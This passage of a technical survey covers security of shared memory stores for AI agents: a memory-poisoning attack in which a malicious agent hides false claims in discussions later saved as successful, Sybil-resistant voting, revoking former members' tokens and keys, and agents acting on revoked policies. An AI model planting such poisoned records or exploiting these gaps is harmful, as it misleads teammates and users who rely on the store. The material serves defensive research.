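| Claim simply stated in the final discussion | 3.6% | 18.1% | 11.9% |
| Poisoned record, attacker absent at the end | 22.9% | 60.2% | 49.3% |
| Full attack | 32.5% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| Full attack, with auditing | 15.7% | 45.8% | 67.2% |
| Full attack on G-Memory | 22.2% | 34.2% | 39.5% |
| Full attack on G-Memory, with auditing | 7.4% | 17.7% | 27.6% |

The attack succeeded least often on MMLU-Pro, where agents can often work out the answer again themselves. But that didn't protect Gemma 4 31B, the other model tested. It almost always rejected the claim in discussion, where the attack succeeded only 2.1–7.6% of the time, but the full attack succeeded 87.8–92.6% of the time, so the model evidently trusted the team's records more than a teammate's claims.

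This happens because the system labels a whole discussion "successful" when the team answers its question correctly. But a correct answer to one question is no evidence for a side remark about another. During the discussion, the remark is one agent's claim, and the other two can challenge it. When it is later retrieved from memory, it appears as part of something the whole team got right. Even if the transcript shows which agent wrote it, the note at the top credits the team.

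One medical question was about which drug to avoid in a patient with heart disease. When the malicious agent only argued for oxytocin, another agent replied that the drug to avoid was methylergometrine, and the team answered correctly. With the poisoned record, an agent still acknowledged the problem with methylergometrine but chose oxytocin because of the saved guidance. In a question about discounts, an agent calculated the correct price of $4,210.78 but chose $4,738.42 for the same reason.

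Repetition may explain some of the difference, because up to three retrieved discussions can contain the same claim. The direct comparison doesn't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of the label.

G-Memory, an existing memory system for teams of agents, weakened the attack. It organises past work into general insights, questions and transcripts, and returns only the most relevant successful transcript and three insights. A saved poisoned discussion therefore reached the target question in 51–58% of cases, compared with 87–100% with the basic memory.

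The auditor, a separate model called GPT-5.4 mini, read the discussions afterwards. An attack counted as stopped if the auditor flagged any of the three planting discussions or the final one. In the basic memory, it flagged a planting discussion in 34% of TruthfulQA cases but only 3% of MedMCQA cases, where a false medical claim is hard to recognise without specialist knowledge. Ahn and Chang ran the auditor only on attacked discussions, so they don't report how often it would wrongly flag an honest agent.

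The attacker in these tests knew the exact sequence of future tasks. A real attacker rarely would, though many companies have recurring jobs such as a quarterly report. The tests also used only multiple-choice questions with an answer key and ran each condition once. On the other hand, the attacker used a fixed template and never adapted it to get past the auditor.

Ahn and Chang recommend checking each contribution before storing it, but they didn't test this. A simple version would save the answer and its reasoning, leave out remarks about other questions, and keep each author's name beside what they wrote. MAPLE-Guard raises trust in an entry when a team does well after using it. This could make the problem worse, because a MIMPA record would gain trust from every question to which the lie it contains didn't apply.

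### One attacker with many votes

In cq, one person with five accounts can raise a new entry to full confidence. Such accounts are called Sybil identities, and they are a particular problem with agents because one person can run many agents at once.

PerMIT, Jiang and colleagues' system that hides untrusted text from an agent until someone approves it, can also count approvals across a community. Each approval covers one exact text and one tool, and each identity counts only once per entry. When an entry has *N* approvals for a tool, it becomes "community-confirmed", and later users can use it without checking it themselves. The quorum, *N*, was 10 in the main tests.

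If anyone rejects the entry first, the system flags it and stops it from being promoted. Members can still use it after checking it themselves. The next people who need it form a panel of up to *k* = 31, and only people who have not yet judged that text may vote. If *m* = 20 accept it, it can go back to collecting approvals. If 12 reject it, the system removes it. Both outcomes can't happen, since that would take 32 votes.

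An attacker could also try to block good entries by rejecting everything. Members therefore lose the right to start disputes if the panel repeatedly rules against the ones they start. Members whose entries are removed must wait before submitting more.

A poisoned entry can get through in two ways. Either every honest member who sees it before it reaches the quorum approves it, or someone rejects it and the panel wrongly clears it. For one attempt, Jiang and colleagues prove that the chance of promotion is at most

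(1 − q_pre)^(N − f) + P_panel

where P_panel is the sum, for every *h* from m − f_s to k − f_s, of

C(k − f_s, h) × (1 − q_pan)^h × q_pan^(k − f_s − h)

The remaining symbols are:

- *f*: the number of identities the attacker ever controls
- f_s: how many of those can ever sit on a panel
- q_pre: the lowest chance that an honest member spots the poison before any dispute
- q_pan: the lowest chance that an honest panel member spots it
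- *h*: the number of honest panel members who wrongly accept the entry
- C(k − f_s, h): the number of ways to choose those *h* people from the k − f_s honest members of the panel

This example uses *N* = 10, *k* = 31, *m* = 20, *f* = 2 and f_s = 1, and assumes that an honest reviewer spots the poison 60% of the time. The attacker supplies two of the ten approvals, so eight honest members have to miss the poison, which has a probability of 0.4⁸, or 0.066%. On the panel, the attacker has one vote, so at least 19 of the 30 honest members have to accept the entry, which has a probability of 0.830%. The total is 0.896%, or about 1 in 112.

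This limit applies to each attempt. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts with that chance of success would have a 59% chance of getting at least one entry through, so restricting resubmission is an important part of the defence.

The limit on identities is even more important. If the attacker controls ten accounts instead of two, *N* − *f* is zero and the first term becomes 1, so the attacker can promote an entry without fooling anyone. The calculation is useful only if ten accounts are hard to obtain, for example because someone checks who owns them.

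### Why better reviewers matter more than extra votes

Using other values in the formula shows how little a larger quorum can achieve:

| Quorum | Reviewers spot 50% of poison | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.4% | 0.90% | 0.023% |
| 20 | 10.0% | 0.83% | 0.016% |

Doubling the quorum barely changes the result because the panel term doesn't contain *N*. Raising accuracy from 60% to 70% with a quorum of 10 reduces the risk by a factor of about 39.

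The quorum matters when it is very small. If members spot only 40% of poisoned entries before a dispute and 60% on the panel, raising *N* from 3 to 14 lowers the limit from about 61% to 1%. Raising it further helps little. A higher acceptance threshold for the panel would help, but it would also remove more good entries. With *m* = 20, Jiang and colleagues kept both kinds of panel error below 1% in their simulations.

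The formula also assumes that each honest reviewer has at least the stated chance of spotting the poison even after earlier reviewers have missed it. This fails if reviewers tend to miss the same entries. Suppose they all run the same model and always make the same mistakes. If that model misses 40% of poisoned entries, all 30 honest panel members will miss the same 40%, and the panel will be no better than one reviewer.

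Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, makes the same point about groups of agents in general. His proposed system for reviewing shared knowledge uses several protections:

- New accounts have little voting weight and can't review entries until they have taken part often enough.
- Reviewers commit to a vote before seeing anyone else's, so they can't copy the majority.
- Members with better records have more influence.

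Johnson simulated 100 agents of seven types and measured precision, the share of accepted entries that deserved acceptance. Under moderate attack, his system reached 82.6%, compared with 79.1% for a simple majority vote. Under heavier attack, his system reached 80.7% and the majority vote 74.0%. Secret voting contributed the most, adding more than eight percentage points.

But secret voting only prevents copying. Agents that run the same model can still reach the same wrong answer separately, and Johnson's system doesn't require reviewers to use different models. It also rewards members for voting with the final decision, so a shared mistake would improve the reputation of everyone who made it. The rule for new accounts mostly delays an attacker, who can behave well until their accounts are trusted.

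### How PerMIT's voting performed

Jiang and colleagues simulated five billion attempts to promote a poisoned entry, using nine strategies that included stopping after a rejection and resubmitting later. None beat the calculated limit. In a separate simulation of 120 users sharing 122 entries, reusing community approvals saved each user an average of 2.36 checks, or 38%. The simulated reviewers had fixed error rates, so the simulations test the rules and the mathematics but not the accuracy of real reviewers.

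In a further test, 12, 24, 60 or 90 agents built a shared store while solving simulated customer-support problems for a telecoms company. With 90 agents, the finished stores held 45–64 entries. A new agent using one scored higher than an agent without shared knowledge:

| Model | No shared knowledge | Community-confirmed entries | All entries, without the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
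| Kimi K2.5 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| GLM-5 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Across the four community sizes, the gains were statistically significant for Sonnet and Kimi but not for GLM-5, which had little room to improve. A similar experiment in banking found no benefit, probably because agents could already look up the answers in the documents provided.

The last column suggests that the vote also kept out useful knowledge. Agents given every entry scored higher on average with all three models, although Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether the differences were significant. The comparison also didn't measure how well each store resisted attacks, which is the vote's purpose.

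Reviewing per agent stayed roughly level as the community grew from 24 to 90 agents. The smallest community, with 12 agents, had too few members for a panel to clear or remove a disputed entry, so disputes there remained unresolved.

The researchers also submitted 12 entries containing prompt injections, and the community promoted none of them. With only 12 attempts, there would be about a 5% chance of this result even if 22% of such entries got through on average. The attackers didn't adapt their text to the reviewers, and the tests didn't include a false but plausible fact like those in MIMPA. Each community also drew all its reviewers from a single model family, so their votes were probably far from independent.

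## Revoked members who can still get in

A store's managers withdraw a member's permission when they catch the member being dishonest or when a contractor's job ends. Closing the account is not enough, because the former member and their agents may still have other means of access.

### What a former member may still hold

| What survives | How it gives access | Can revocation reach it? |
|---|---|---|
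| Access token | Servers accept it until it expires | Yes, if servers check for revocation before then |
| Cached permission | A server or agent reuses an earlier approval without checking again | Yes, once the cache is cleared or refreshed |
| Credentials given to sub-agents | The helpers keep working after their parent loses access | Only if the store can link them to the former member |
| Key that signs tokens | The holder can make new tokens, even for other people's accounts | Yes, by replacing the key and rejecting everything signed with the old one |
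| Decryption key | It opens any entry encrypted with it that the holder can get hold of | The key itself stays out of reach, but the group can stop using it |
| Copies already read | Files, notes and text in an agent's memory | No |

Cached permissions are easy to overlook. *Shared Agent Memory Is a Permissions Problem*, a blog post from the access-control vendor Permit.io, gives the example of a user who loses access to a code repository at 2:00 but can still read about it at 2:01 through an agent's cached context. The post recommends checking permission at every retrieval. Permit.io sells software that does this, but the advice is sound.

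Nobody can recall the entries a member copied before being revoked. TechTarget's *Residual access failures put data at risk* advises companies to lock and wipe their own laptops when someone leaves, which also removes saved passwords, certificates and session tokens. A company can't do the same to a contractor's own machine. If a copied entry contains a password or an API key, the only useful response is to change it.

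### A signing key that outlived a job

A breach at Coupang, a South Korean online retailer, shows how much damage a former employee can do with a key that still works. According to The Star's *South Korea blames Coupang data breach on management failure, not sophisticated attack* (2026), the country's science ministry accused a former engineer of stealing a signing key and using it to make fake login tokens. The engineer had helped build the login system and left in November 2024, but Coupang didn't cancel the key straight away.

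The Korea Times (2026) reports that the attacker ran some tests and then copied data in bulk with web-crawling tools. *Coupang breach tied to stolen key, forged 'electronic pass,' South Korea finds* (Lee, 2026) reports that the forged passes got through Coupang's gateway without a normal login for months. Investigators counted about 33.67 million leaked records. They also found that the attacker had viewed delivery addresses and similar information around 150 million times, according to The Asia Business Daily.

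To stop this, Coupang needed to replace the signing key and check each token against a record of those it had issued. Closing the engineer's own account would not have stopped it, because the key could produce tokens for customers' accounts. Shorter token lifetimes wouldn't have helped, since a forger can always make a new token. The Asia Business Daily reports that Coupang had no system for tracking the history of its signing keys, so it couldn't detect their misuse.

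Coupang disputes part of the official account. The investigators reported 50,000 queries about access codes for building lobbies, but Coupang says these reached only 2,609 accounts with such codes. It also says there is no evidence of secondary harm. Woo (2026), in *S. Korea*, reports that the privacy regulator fined Coupang about 624.6 billion won in June 2026 over the leak and unauthorised data collection, and put the number of people affected at roughly 37.55 million.

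This attacker was after shoppers' data, but a knowledge store that agents share could fail in the same way if it gives them signed tokens.

### Tokens and the staleness window

The staleness window is the time, or the number of operations, between a revocation and its enforcement everywhere. A small store on one server can check every request against a current list of members, which makes the window almost zero. Larger systems often avoid this check by having an authority issue a signed token that lists the holder's permissions and an expiry time. Each server accepts the token until it expires.

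Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, points out that the possible damage depends on how fast the holder works. In the worst case, the authority revokes a member just after issuing a token:

unauthorised operations ≤ speed × token lifetime

An agent that makes 30 writes a minute with a 60-minute token can make up to 1,800 writes after its owner has lost permission. If the revocation comes at a random moment in the token's life, the average is 900. An agent ten times as fast could make up to 18,000.

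Parakhin's alternative is a token that works for a fixed number of operations. With a limit of 50, an agent has to ask for a new token after 50 writes, and the authority refuses if the agent has been revoked. A former member can therefore make at most 50 writes, however fast it sends them, which is 36 times fewer than with the 60-minute token.

He compared four methods in a simulation of an agent that makes 100 operations per time step:

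| Method | What limits the damage | Unauthorised operations |
|---|---|---|
| Tell every agent at once, with a 5-step network delay | Speed × delay | 500 |
| Have the agent check every 23 steps, with a 1-step delay | Speed × (interval + delay) | 2,400 |
| Wait for a 60-step token to expire | Speed × lifetime | 6,000 |
| Give the token a budget of 50 operations | Budget | 50 |

The agent worked at a constant speed, so the simulation could only confirm the multiplication. A second scenario, with ten slower agents at a bank, was less favourable to budgets. Telling every agent at once allowed an average of 14.9 unauthorised operations, expiry allowed 29.9 and a budget of 60 allowed 32.3. The tokens had only 20 steps left when the authority revoked them, and the slow agents took a long time to use up their budgets.

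In a third scenario, the budget reduced unauthorised operations by a factor of 184 compared with expiry, but the tokens lasted ten times as long as the simulation, so none could expire during it. Checking every ten steps allowed 10.8 unauthorised operations, slightly fewer than the 16.0 under the budget.

If a token has only a budget, an attacker who makes one write a day could also use a 50-operation token for 50 days. Tokens should therefore have both a budget and an expiry time, with access ending when either limit is reached.

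The store also has to do the counting, because a former member can alter their own agent to ignore its counter. If four servers each count to 50 separately, the same token might allow 200 operations. A single request could export the whole store, so a budget for reading should count the entries returned. Even 50 writes is a lot when one poisoned entry may be enough to do harm. Parakhin acknowledges that his limit applies to the number of operations and not to the harm they do, and that an attacker could save the budget for the most damaging ones.

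### What smaller budgets cost

The share of operations that need an extra check with the authority is 2% with a budget of 50 and 10% with a budget of 10. The agent in the example would renew its token 36 times an hour instead of once.

Availability suffers more, because an honest agent making 30 writes a minute uses up its budget and has to stop within 100 seconds of the authority going down. With a 60-minute token, it could continue for up to an hour. The store could let agents continue during an outage, but a revoked member could then regain access by waiting for one, or by flooding the authority with traffic to cause one. A reasonable compromise is to let agents keep reading low-risk entries while the authority is down and block everything else.

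### Credentials passed to sub-agents

An agent often starts helpers and gives each a credential for part of its work. Parakhin's limit applies to each credential separately, so if a revoked agent has ten helpers with budgets of 50 operations each, they can perform 500 operations on top of the agent's own 50. Drawing the helpers' budgets from their parent's would keep the total at 50.

The helpers can be hard to find. With some token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, an agent can turn its token into a narrower one without contacting the authority. This is fast and works offline, but the authority may not know that the new token exists. Parakhin quotes the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online login, as calling revocation in such chains of tokens "largely unsolved."

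If every derived token carries the identifier of the original grant, a server that has learned of the revocation can reject all tokens descended from that grant, including those it has never seen. This doesn't work if a helper has used its access to create a separate account or API key. The store needs a record of who requested each credential, and it should stop the former member's agents from creating new credentials before it starts removing the old ones. Otherwise, a helper could create a replacement during the clean-up.

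In Parakhin's design, a chain's revocation is complete only when every sub-agent has confirmed it. A hostile or disconnected sub-agent may never reply, so servers should reject its token without waiting for confirmation.

### Changing the group's key

Some stores encrypt their entries so that the operator can't read them. Blocking a former member's token then leaves the decryption key in their hands, and they could use it on encrypted data from a backup or a careless colleague. CS 161's revoked user is in this position. The group therefore has to change its key:

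1. An authorised member announces the removal.
2. A remaining member generates a new random key. If the new key came from the old one alone, the former member could calculate it too.
3. This member encrypts the new key separately for each of the other remaining members, using their public keys, and sends it to them.
4. The others decrypt the new key, and everyone uses it for new entries from then on.

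This protects future entries but not those already in the store. The group can re-encrypt the old entries immediately or re-encrypt each one the next time somebody edits it.

Suppose the store has 100,000 entries and members edit 200 different ones a day. Re-encrypting the whole store at once means processing all 100,000 entries. Re-encrypting each entry only when someone edits it spreads out the work, but it would take at least 500 days, and entries that nobody edits would stay under the old key forever. That could be much of a knowledge store, since an entry describing a fix for a stable interface may never need an edit.

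Immediate re-encryption helps with entries that the former member was allowed to read but never downloaded. It has no effect on private copies or old backups. If the group waits, it depends on the server to keep the encrypted data away from the former member. Keyhive, an access-control system from the research lab Ink & Switch, has a separate permission for fetching encrypted data without being able to decrypt it, which *Welcome to the Keyhive* calls "pull" access. Removing pull access is sensible in any case, but it is better to re-encrypt the most sensitive entries at once.

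### Forward secrecy and post-compromise security

Encrypted messaging systems try to limit what an attacker gains from a stolen key. Forward secrecy prevents an attacker who steals a member's current keys from reading older messages, but only if members delete old keys after using them. Post-compromise security also prevents the attacker from reading later messages once the affected member switches to fresh keys.

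A shared store needs post-compromise security more than forward secrecy. Without post-compromise security, someone who copied a member's keys once could keep reading new entries indefinitely. Forward secrecy is hard to provide because new members need to read old entries, and Keyhive deliberately gives it up. Each encrypted chunk of a Keyhive document includes the keys to the chunks before it, so a person with one key can open all the earlier history but nothing later. A removed member therefore gains no access to new chunks, but a thief who steals a current member's key can get the entire history.

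### How a key tree saves work

Encrypting a new key separately for everyone is slow in a large group. Messaging Layer Security (MLS), an internet standard for encrypted group messaging, reduces the work with a tree of keys. Barnes, Beurdouche and colleagues (2023), in *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Protocol*, also known as RFC 9420, define how it works. This is the tree for a group of eight:

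```
               root
           /          \
       ABCD            EFGH
      /    \          /    \
    AB      CD      EF      GH
   /  \    /  \    /  \    /  \
  A    B  C    D  E    F  G    H
```

Members are at the bottom. Every position above them has its own pair of keys, and only the members below that position know the private key. A and B both know the private key for AB, for example, while all eight know the one for the root. Suppose H removes B:

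1. The group erases B's position and the keys at AB, ABCD and the root, because B knows them.
2. H generates a new random secret for GH. A one-way function turns it into a secret for EFGH, and then turns that into one for the root.
3. H encrypts the GH secret for G. H encrypts the EFGH secret once with the EF key, which both E and F can use. The root secret goes to C and D with the CD key, and to A with A's own key.
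4. Each member decrypts one secret and calculates any others above it. All seven now have the new root secret, from which they derive the group's next key.
5. They delete the outdated secrets.

H needed four encryptions instead of six, and B can't open any of them. In a full tree of 1,024 members, a removal takes 9 to 18 encryptions instead of 1,022, depending on the positions of the remover and the removed member. The number grows with the logarithm of the group's size, so doubling the group adds at most two encryptions.

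H refilled only the root, so AB and ABCD are still blank. The blank at AB adds no encryptions, because A is the only member left below it and already has a separate key. But ABCD stays blank until A, C or D updates their keys, and until then anyone on the right side of the tree has to encrypt separately for A and for CD. Further removals and key updates can leave more blanks. If every position above the members is blank, the sender must again encrypt separately for each person.

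Overhead can rise well before that point. Auerbach, Cueto Noval and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Group-Key Agreement*, analysed groups in which randomly chosen members propose key updates and another randomly chosen member applies them. Even with one proposal per change, the expected overhead exceeds the square root of the group's size, and with more proposals it approaches the full size. For 10,000 members, the square root is 100, while the logarithm is about 13. They also designed a variant that keeps the overhead logarithmic for a moderate number of proposals.

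A store whose agents join and leave throughout the day could have the same problem. It could give each owner, rather than each agent, a place in the tree, but then removing a single hijacked agent would require replacing the keys that all of that owner's agents share.

### Gaps between the account and the key

Revoking a login doesn't automatically change the group's key. Barnes and colleagues let each application decide whether to remove members with revoked credentials, so a company could close someone's account and forget to remove them from the encrypted group.

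A person may also have several places in the tree, because MLS treats every device or program as a separate member. *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Architecture* (Beurdouche, Rescorla and colleagues, RFC 9750) leaves it to the application to find and remove all of a user's entries. A laptop or background agent that the application missed would still receive the new key.

Some groups also publish information that lets newcomers add themselves. A former member who can still get this information, and whose credential still works, may be able to rejoin unless the application forbids it. The safest order is to revoke the credential, remove all of the member's devices and agents, and then check the member list again.

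### Removal without a central server

MLS groups usually rely on a server to put changes in order. If two members change the group at the same moment, everyone applies the first valid change and ignores the second, so the order can determine who gets access. Yen's *E2EE in the Local-First Setting* gives an example in which Alice adds Carol while Bob removes Alice. Carol joins only if the server processes Alice's change first.

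The ordering server is also a weak point. *DMLS vs DMLS*, a talk at the 2026 FOSDEM conference, notes that if the server fails, members can still send messages but can't change the group. This means they can't remove anyone until the server is back, and a malicious operator could block a removal.

Keyhive has to work without such a server, even when people are offline for long periods. Each change records which earlier changes its author had seen. If Alice and Bob each make a change without seeing the other's, the system treats the two changes as simultaneous, whatever their clocks showed.

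Its key tree, BeeKEM, is closely based on the one in MLS. *BeeKEM* (Yen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) presents it as the first decentralised design with both security proofs and logarithmic overhead in the common case. The worst case is still linear. According to Ink & Switch's *Group Key Agreement with BeeKEM*, an earlier decentralised design always has linear overhead and targets groups of about 100, while BeeKEM is meant for thousands.

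Suppose Bob replaces his own key just as Alice removes him. Merging the two changes carelessly could put his new key back into the tree and restore his access. BeeKEM prevents this by applying removals after all other simultaneous changes, which erases Bob's update along with every key on his path to the root. A remaining member then has to update their own key to give the group a new root secret.

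If two honest members update their keys at the same time, BeeKEM keeps both results until a later update replaces them. Keeping only one would be dangerous, because the member who made that update encrypted the new secret with the other member's old key, which an attacker might have. Keeping both requires extra encryptions until the later update.

Without a server, members must also keep old secrets for longer. While Bob is offline, Alice may encrypt something with a key that he has just replaced, and he needs the old secret to read it. Yen writes that the current version of BeeKEM keeps all of a member's old secrets, which rules out forward secrecy. *Decentralized Messaging Layer Security* (Kohbrok, 2025) describes the same conflict in a proposed version of MLS that has no ordering server.

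BeeKEM determines which keys survive, but a store also needs a rule for entries written around the time of the removal. Suppose Alice removes Bob at noon while Dana is on a train without a connection. At one o'clock, Dana's agent writes an entry and encrypts it with the old key. If the agent uploads the entry unchanged and Bob obtains the encrypted data, he can read it. When the agent reconnects, it should therefore fetch membership changes first, then encrypt the entry again with the new key before uploading it.

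Bob's own entries are harder to deal with. An entry from him that arrives at two o'clock could be an honest fix that his agent wrote offline before noon. He could also have written it after learning of his removal and left the removal out of the list of changes he had seen. The signature would be valid either way, and the timestamp proves nothing because Bob's computer supplied it. Ink & Switch says that such back-dating is always possible. *Welcome to the Keyhive* leaves open how to handle it, and also what should happen when a document's only two administrators remove each other at the same time.

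A store could accept a removed member's entries only if a remaining member had received them before hearing of the removal, and hold the rest for review. This would delay some honest work and might also hold up entries that build on it. But agents will act on whatever the store accepts, so a late entry from a removed member shouldn't reach them without review.

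## What revoked members leave in the store

A contractor whose access ends after a year may leave hundreds of entries in the store, and cancelling their keys and tokens changes none of them. Three actions are easy to confuse here:

| Action | What it changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking a member | Their keys and permissions stop working | Everything they wrote |
| Revoking an entry | The store marks the entry as no longer valid | The text, and anything agents derived from it |
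| Deleting an entry | The store removes the text | Copies, backups and anything agents derived from it |

Many memory systems use soft revocation. When new information contradicts an entry, they mark it as invalid but keep it. This preserves the history for audits and makes mistakes reversible, but it protects agents only if something checks the mark before they read the entry.

### Agents that followed a cancelled policy

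Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether five memory systems make that check: Graphiti and Zep (which share an engine), Mem0, LangMem and cognee. With no attacker involved, they stored in each system an old policy that allowed something harmful and a newer policy that prohibited it. In one scenario, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release.

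They then asked the store an ordinary question and passed the results to an agent, which chose between a safe and an unsafe action. The agent saw the text of the entries but not their dates or status, which is how applications normally use such systems. Eight of the nine scenarios followed this pattern, and the ninth used a stored instruction to grant access. Nine models each ran every scenario ten times, for a total of 810 trials per configuration.

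With its default settings, Graphiti returned the revoked policy every time and ranked it above its replacement. Mem0 did the same only after the researchers overrode its filter for expired entries.

| Configuration | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| Graphiti, default | 358 of 810 (44.2%) |
| Mem0, filter overridden | 341 of 810 (42.1%) |
| Both together | 699 of 1,620 (43.1%) |
| Both, with revoked entries filtered out | 0 of 1,620 |
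| Mem0, default | 0 of 810 |

The rate ranged from 15.0% for Grok-4-Fast to 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and more capable models weren't consistently safer. Telling the models to disregard superseded facts only reduced the overall rate to 37.2%, because the prompt didn't show which facts were superseded.

The scenario mattered more. Agents took the unsafe action in 81.0% of trials when their standing instructions didn't mention it and in 12.9% when the instructions prohibited it. The two sets of trials used different scenarios, so the gap doesn't measure how much a prohibition helps. In a separate test with decoy tools, agents used the dangerous tool in 17.2% of runs, so the 43.1% is a poor estimate of how often a working agent would do damage.

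Shen and colleagues think the old policies ranked first because their wording was more absolute. They wrote the policies themselves, so the order could differ in a real store. In either order, an agent that receives both policies has no way to tell which one is in force.

### How the systems failed

In the trials above, the researchers saved the policies in each system's own format. In another set-up, they supplied ordinary text saying that one policy had replaced another and left each system to work out the revocation. Between the two set-ups, the systems failed in three ways:

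- Cognee, LangMem and Mem0 stored both policies from the text but didn't record the revocation in any scenario.
- Zep recorded it in six of the nine scenarios but didn't show the mark to the application, which therefore couldn't filter on it.
- Graphiti showed the mark but returned the entry anyway, as did Mem0 with the override. Graphiti also missed the revocation in five of the nine scenarios when it had to work from text.

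The paper's abstract goes too far in saying that no system enforces revocation by default. Mem0's default filter worked whenever an entry had a mark, but Mem0 didn't create the mark when it had to interpret ordinary text.

Checks of origin don't show whether the old policy still applies. The organisation did write it, so a signature would correctly show that an authorised person wrote it and nobody had changed it. Tracking its derivation, as MemLineage does, would also lead back to a trusted source.

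A reader could also check whether the signer is still a member. That would catch the contractor's entries, but it would hide the honest ones too and miss a policy that a current member had withdrawn.

### A guard that checks entries as agents read them

Shen and colleagues built a guard that sits between the agent and the memory system and examines whatever the system returns:

1. It withholds any entry with a visible revocation mark.
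2. It compares the remaining entries in pairs. Two entries conflict if they share at least 45% of the shorter one's distinct content words and also show a sign of disagreement, such as opposite terms, different numbers or a "not" in only one of them.
3. If both entries in a conflicting pair have dates, it withholds the older one. Otherwise it keeps both and reports the conflict.

For example, "a release needs 1 approval" conflicts with "a release needs 2 approvals", so the guard would withhold the older entry. The guard deletes nothing and reports what it withheld to the application. An earlier version used the ranking to decide between entries without dates. As a result, on one system it kept the revoked policy and withheld the current one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%.

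When the marks were visible, the guard and a simple filter both prevented every unsafe action. When the systems had to work from ordinary text, the guard still prevented every unsafe action on both Mem0 configurations, while the filter let through 5 and 24 in 810 trials.

The guard did much worse on Zep, where unsafe actions fell only from 364 to 315. Zep splits a policy into several facts and revokes only some of them, and the guard caught 4 of the 14 revoked facts. On cognee and Graphiti, unsafe actions rose slightly with the guard. Across all the systems working from text, the guard withheld 22 of 132 current entries.

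The guard needs a newer entry with different content for its comparison. If a manager revokes a contractor's entry without writing a replacement, and the store loses or hides the revocation mark, the guard has nothing to compare the entry with.

### When an agent records what it did

An agent that follows a revoked policy may save its decision as a new entry, which a filter lets through because it has no revocation mark. Shen and colleagues tested this on Graphiti by saving such decisions and giving related tasks to new agents, with the filter on. When they wrote the decisions directly into the store, the new agents took the unsafe action in 71.6% of runs on the first task and 83.1% on the third. When the decisions went through Graphiti's usual processing, which discarded most of them, the rate was 7.5–12.8%.

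A second agent that reads the same store is not an independent check. In one test without a filter, a reviewing agent asked its own question and never saw the first agent's proposal. It still chose the unsafe action in 341 of the 354 runs in which the first agent had done so. Filtering every agent's reads from the start prevented this.

### What deletion leaves behind

Deletion is often incomplete, though it seems safer than marking. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists places where traces of one item can survive: conversation logs, summaries, search indexes, lessons that agents drew from it, shared stores and audit records.

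Deleting a memory can create another copy of it. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, found that Mem0 writes the text of a deleted memory into a history file. In one test, they deleted every memory about two messages that contained three secrets. No active memory mentioned the secrets afterwards, but all three were still in Mem0's files. An agent couldn't retrieve them, but anyone who stole the files could read them.

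An agent that is already running may also have the text in its working state. In the *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) experiments, deleting the stored record changed nothing because the content survived in the agent's answer, summary, plan and cache.

Asking the agent to forget something is even less reliable. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) found that most memory systems changed nothing in response. A basic retrieval system saved the request as another entry. LangMem sometimes deleted facts that no request had mentioned, such as the user's street address.

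In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) poisoned memories in 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model, then asked the agents to repair them. A repair counted as successful only if it removed the malicious content and kept every required harmless memory. The agents succeeded in 56.1% of the poisoned cases.

Lin and colleagues propose setting a maximum acceptable rate of exposure before testing a deletion. Testers then look for the content with direct, reworded and multi-step questions, before and after the deletion. They must also state what they can access, because content that ordinary retrieval no longer returns may still be in a summary or log.

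### A contractor's entry and two summaries

Suppose a contractor wrote an entry, A, advising that if a refund request times out, the agent should resend it with a new request number. The payment provider uses the number to recognise repeats, so an agent that follows this advice could refund the customer twice. One agent combined A with eleven honest entries into B, a list of payment tips. Another combined A with four honest entries into C, a refund checklist that three members endorsed. The company then removed the contractor for dishonesty, without knowing that A is false.

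| Choice | What the company loses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delete A, B and C | The honest parts of B and C, and the endorsements | Unrecorded copies survive, and an attacker may be able to trigger the deletion of much more |
| Withdraw all three and re-review them | Reviewers' time, and the use of B and C in the meantime | Reviewers approve the bad advice, or can't rebuild B and C |
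| Keep all three | Nothing immediately | Agents send double refunds |

The endorsements are a weak reason to keep C, because the three members may have used the checklist only for refunds that went through normally and so never tested the advice on timeouts. MIMPA exploited the same weakness by hiding a lie in discussions that had produced correct answers.

Counting an entry's sources can also hide that part of it depends on only one. The method in *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) separates entries that depend only on a deleted source from those with other support. C has four other sources, so the method would class it as shared, even though its advice on timeouts comes from A alone.

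Removing only A would achieve little. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that writes reusable skills and consults them when writing new ones. Bad skills eventually lowered its performance, and removing the ones responsible recovered only 17% of the loss because later skills had inherited their flaws.

### How deletion spreads to honest work

To delete everything derived from A, the store needs a record of which entries those are. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing memory systems and found that 69.8–94.3% of affected entries remained usable after a source was deleted, corrected or made obsolete. Withdrawing the whole chain of derived entries reduced this to zero when the derivation records were complete. When 1% of the links were missing, 17.7% of affected entries remained usable, because one missing link can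 hide every later entry in the chain.

LinEra, a system by Ameur and colleagues, records all the input the model had when it wrote an entry, so nobody has to judge which sources influenced it. The system calculates the entry's encryption key from the keys of all those sources. Destroying one source's key therefore makes everything derived from that source unreadable, even in old backups. Copies that someone took out of the system earlier are unaffected.

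This approach also deletes entries whose writer saw the source but didn't use it. If a random share *p* of sources is deleted, an entry written from *f* sources survives with probability of about (1 − *p*)^*f*. When 1% of sources are deleted, an entry with 4 sources has a 96% chance of surviving, and one with 100 sources has a 37% chance.

In the experiments, deleting 1% of messages destroyed 73.0% of derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries. When it extracted facts from four messages at a time, the loss was 3.8%. Agents also answered questions better with these smaller inputs, even before any deletion.

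A dishonest member could use such a rule to destroy honest members' entries. They could publish useful entries on popular subjects, wait until other agents have read them while writing their own, and then get caught on purpose. Their entries wouldn't have to be false. In one of Ameur and colleagues' tests with session summaries, deleting a single message destroyed 58 derived memories on average. A successful false accusation against an honest member would do the same damage.

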